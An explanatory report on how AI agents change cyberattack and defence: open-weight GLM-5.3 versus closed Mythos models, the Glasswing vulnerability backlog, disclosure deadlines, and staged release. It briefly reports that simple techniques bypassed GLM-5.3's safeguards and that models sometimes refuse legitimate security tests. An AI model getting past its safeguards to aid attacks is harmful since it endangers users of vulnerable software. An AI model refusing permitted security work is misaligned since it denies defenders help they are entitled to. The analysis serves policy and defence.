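If failed attempts have no consequences, a more reliable agent only saves the attacker time and money. On a monitored network, it gets in far more often than a less reliable one, and its relative advantage is greatest where detection is best. Attackers therefore have good reason to train an agent beforehand and rehearse on private copies of the target. Today's agents often reveal their presence, as Liu and colleagues found on simulated networks, and decoys can make detection more likely. A failed attempt may also reveal the exploit, which would let defenders fix the flaw.

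Detection protects a particular company better than it protects companies in general. With the weaker agent and a 50% chance of detection, an attacker who tries 20 similar companies gets into at least one 86% of the time, unless the first targets warn the others.

### How long the strongest models stay ahead

An attacker who uses a commercial model also risks discovery by its provider. Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking and can close accounts. The news site Newsroom America (2026) explains that once an attacker has downloaded a model, nobody can screen its use or revoke access to it. The small Linux model that Normann and colleagues trained, for example, runs cheaply on one graphics card, though it was reliable only on familiar kinds of weakness.

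Larger open (or open-weight) models have a wider range of abilities. The Chinese company Z.ai released one of these, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report Anthropic's tests of the model. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attacks, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports an exploit-building test in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could explain. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

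Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, the best closed models can complete tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. This gives defenders with access to the closed models a substantial advantage, but they have to search for vulnerabilities and repair them quickly to benefit from it.

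According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. Lambert sees this as a reason not to ban open models. A month is a short time, though, and investigators may struggle to tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine. Anthropic sells competing models, so its warning also serves its commercial interests. But the US government's CAISI, which sells no models, rated GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable of cyber tasks.

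### Finding has outrun fixing

The number of known flaws has grown quickly. Security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) puts the total above 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

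Attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that has stayed roughly constant. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has probably doubled too, to about 1,400.

VulnCheck also tracks flaws credited to Anthropic, many of them from Project Glasswing, which since April has given selected organisations access to Mythos models for defensive work. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws, or 0.45%. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But the project aims to get flaws repaired before attackers exploit them, so the low figure could also mean that it is working. Many of the flaws were also recent, so attackers may still exploit some of them.

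Anthropic lists the flaws it finds in open-source software in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, sets out VulnCheck's analysis of the update of 2 November:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings that Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
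| – not yet sent to maintainers | 193 |
| – sent to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked as fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,083 valid findings that maintainers had received. They are 0.6% of all findings, but maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Anthropic had also added well over half of the listed findings since early September, which left maintainers little time to deal with them.

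The ledger probably undercounts repairs too, since Anthropic updates it only occasionally. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a newer total of 629 confirmed repairs for 5,087 reported vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, which is still only 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Some large companies have sped up considerably. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

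Part of the delay comes before maintainers see a finding, while it waits for human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by early October. OSS Scanner avoids this queue by sending unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them, but their maintainers then have to review the findings themselves.

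Waiting has become more dangerous because different people increasingly find the same flaws. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. A duplicate suggests that others, possibly including attackers, can find the flaw too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as a reason to publish sooner. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will normally disclose serious ones after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90. The shorter deadline may speed up repairs, but if a maintainer misses it, attackers can learn about a flaw they can still exploit. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and plans exceptions for software that nobody can update quickly, such as critical infrastructure. The new deadlines won't apply to unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner.

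To cope with its workload, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public since 26 October, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, and the last curl flaw rated high dates from October 2023.

A fix protects only the people who install it, and Stenberg expects installation to take even longer than the fix itself. Publishing a fix also shows where the flaw was. Researchers with AI tools already search each set of curl fixes for omissions and similar mistakes, and attackers can do the same. So far, more reliable agents have helped organisations like Mozilla, which can fix and distribute software quickly, more than they have helped small projects and users who update late.

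### Testing the model an attacker would use

A test of a model as released may understate what an attacker can do with it. Wei and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much an attacker could improve an agent within a fixed computing budget. They note that US liability law may already require developers to consider modifications they can foresee. SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that others had fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing.

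Testers already do part of this voluntarily. AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards for its test, and Fasano and colleagues tried to get around GLM-5.3's. Neither test shows what its model could do after further training for attacks.

The main objection is that nobody can test every modification. Testing on a small budget may miss what a well-funded group could achieve, but a larger budget would be expensive for small developers. Wei and colleagues also excluded outside help, partly because it would make it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model itself, but real attackers can use such help. Results can also become outdated when someone builds a better scaffold, which is a particular problem for open-weight models because their developers can't withdraw them.

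### Restricting the strongest models

Anthropic's company policy is to offer its Mythos models only to vetted users. Security Affairs quotes the company as saying that no AI developer, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards good enough to prevent misuse of models this capable. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access.

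Such limits can fail. The Next Web reports that, on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address in a supplier's system. The limits can also keep out defenders, especially small projects and independent researchers who find it harder to prove who they are. Safeguards on the general versions can hinder defenders too, since models sometimes refuse legitimate security tests.

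Even an effective restriction only delays attackers until a comparable open model appears. For Mythos Preview, that took about five months. Mozilla used the time well, but most open-source flaws in the ledger were still unfixed when those months ended. A longer head start would help little if maintainers can't keep up with the reports.

### Releasing data and weights in stages

Researchers who train security agents can publish their methods and results first, share the data and weights with vetted colleagues, and decide later whether to release them to everyone. Staged release is voluntary, and a developer can skip the intermediate steps, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Safeguards trained into an open model are a poor substitute for staged release, because others can easily retrain the model to comply with harmful requests.

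Trained weights are ready to use but soon fall behind newer models. A dataset may be useful for longer, since an attacker can use it to fine-tune each new open model. That is a reason to be at least as careful with the data as with the weights.

Withholding a dataset may achieve little, however, if others can recreate it. Zhuo and colleagues made theirs from public writeups and an open model, so a description of the method would give a capable team most of what it needed. Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to check the results, and deprives companies of models they could run without sending private data to a provider. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues more broadly that openness prevents a few companies from controlling the technology.

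### Paying for repairs

Some help with repairs is already available. Anthropic tries to include a patch or workaround with each report, and offers eligible open-source maintainers six months' free use of Claude. Support contracts pay for some of curl's developers to work full time, and Stenberg would like more of the companies that depend on curl to buy one.

Free tools don't replace maintainers' judgement. Some of the patches that came with OSS Scanner's 45 findings were almost exactly right, but more often people had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. Two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the reported bugs were still open. A free scanner can even make the backlog worse if nobody is paid to review its findings. Money for staff would address the shortage more directly, but not immediately, because new developers need time to learn the code before they can judge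 whether a finding matters. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that it was already a little late for short-term help, since the team had more work than it could handle.
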